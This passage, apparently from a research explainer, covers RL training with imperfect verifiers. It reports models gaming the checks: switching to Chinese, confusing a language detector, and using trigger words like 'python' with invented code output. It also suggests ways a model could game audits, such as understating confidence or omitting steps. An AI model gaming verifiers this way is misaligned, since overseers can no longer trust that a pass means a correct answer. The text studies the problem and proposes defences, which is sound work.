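Systematic false rejections did less damage because a model can escape them only by giving right answers in another form. When the verifier rejected English, one model switched to Chinese. The other inserted repetitive English words that confused the program for detecting languages. Both still needed right answers to earn a reward. (If a verifier rejected every answer on some topic, the model would have nothing to learn from on that topic.)

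A check that systematically passes wrong answers rewards the model for giving them. In the experiment that accepted near misses, the false-pass rate rose to almost 100% by about step 50 of 500. This kind of training learns by comparing attempts at the same problem, and by then nearly every attempt earned the same reward, so the model had almost nothing left to learn from.

The outcome also depends on the behaviour that comes with the trigger. Models that learned to begin with "Certainly" mostly still did the arithmetic properly. Those that learned to use "python" stopped writing the working that had produced right answers, and instead wrote something that looked like code, followed by an invented output.

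Error rates measured before training didn't predict these outcomes. A verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer started with a lower false-pass rate than one that accepted them on both sides, but it led to worse final accuracy, especially for one of the two models. This is probably because the one-sided errors taught the models to guess consistently too high or too low.

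These experiments used small models, one type of problem and deliberately simple mistakes, and none of them used a support audit. But the audits described above have weaknesses that a model could learn to exploit in the same way. If an audit uses the model's own stated confidence as the pass mark, the model could report lower confidence. If long traces get more false flags, it could leave out steps. It could also learn to write claims for which the verifier readily supplies a common-sense premise.

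Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. Dorner and colleagues prove that as this penalty shrinks towards zero, the best possible result approaches that of retrying until a trace passes, which is again 85.7% in the running example. With no penalty, any mixture of passing traces earns full reward, including one in which every answer is wrong, so actual training can end up far below 85.7%.

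Occasionally using a perfect verifier helped in some of the experiments by Egashira and colleagues. Using it on one training step in ten mostly restored normal progress when accuracy would otherwise have levelled off, but only slowed the decline when accuracy would have collapsed. Preventing the collapse took a perfect verifier on every second step. In most cases the imperfect verifier's false-pass rate still rose to 100%, because the model learned to combine the trigger with proper working. Such a model can be accurate, but a pass from the imperfect verifier no longer helps show whether its answer is correct.

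### Keeping a sample that the verdict never touches

Anyone who acts on verdicts should keep a labelled sample that the verdicts never affect. They should use it to re-estimate the true-pass and false-pass rates after each round of training and after any other change, such as a new model, verifier, instruction, pass mark or type of question.

The sample should consist of first attempts, drawn before the audit blocks or retries anything. A sample of only accepted answers would show what share of them were correct, but not how many correct answers the audit had rejected. The questions must stay out of training and should not be used to choose the pass mark. Someone has to grade the answers without using the audit, ideally without seeing its verdicts.

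Suppose training leaves accuracy at 60% and the true-pass rate at 80% but raises the false-pass rate from 20% to 40%. The accuracy of answers returned after retrying falls from 85.7% to 75%, even though the pass rate rises from 56% to 64%, which looks like an improvement. Finding the cause requires a set of answers graded as wrong, to measure how often they pass the check.

An 80% chance of detecting a change that large, at the usual 5% significance level, requires about 80 wrong answers before the change and 80 after it. Collecting them means grading about 200 attempts each time if the model is 60% accurate, and about 800 if it is 90% accurate.
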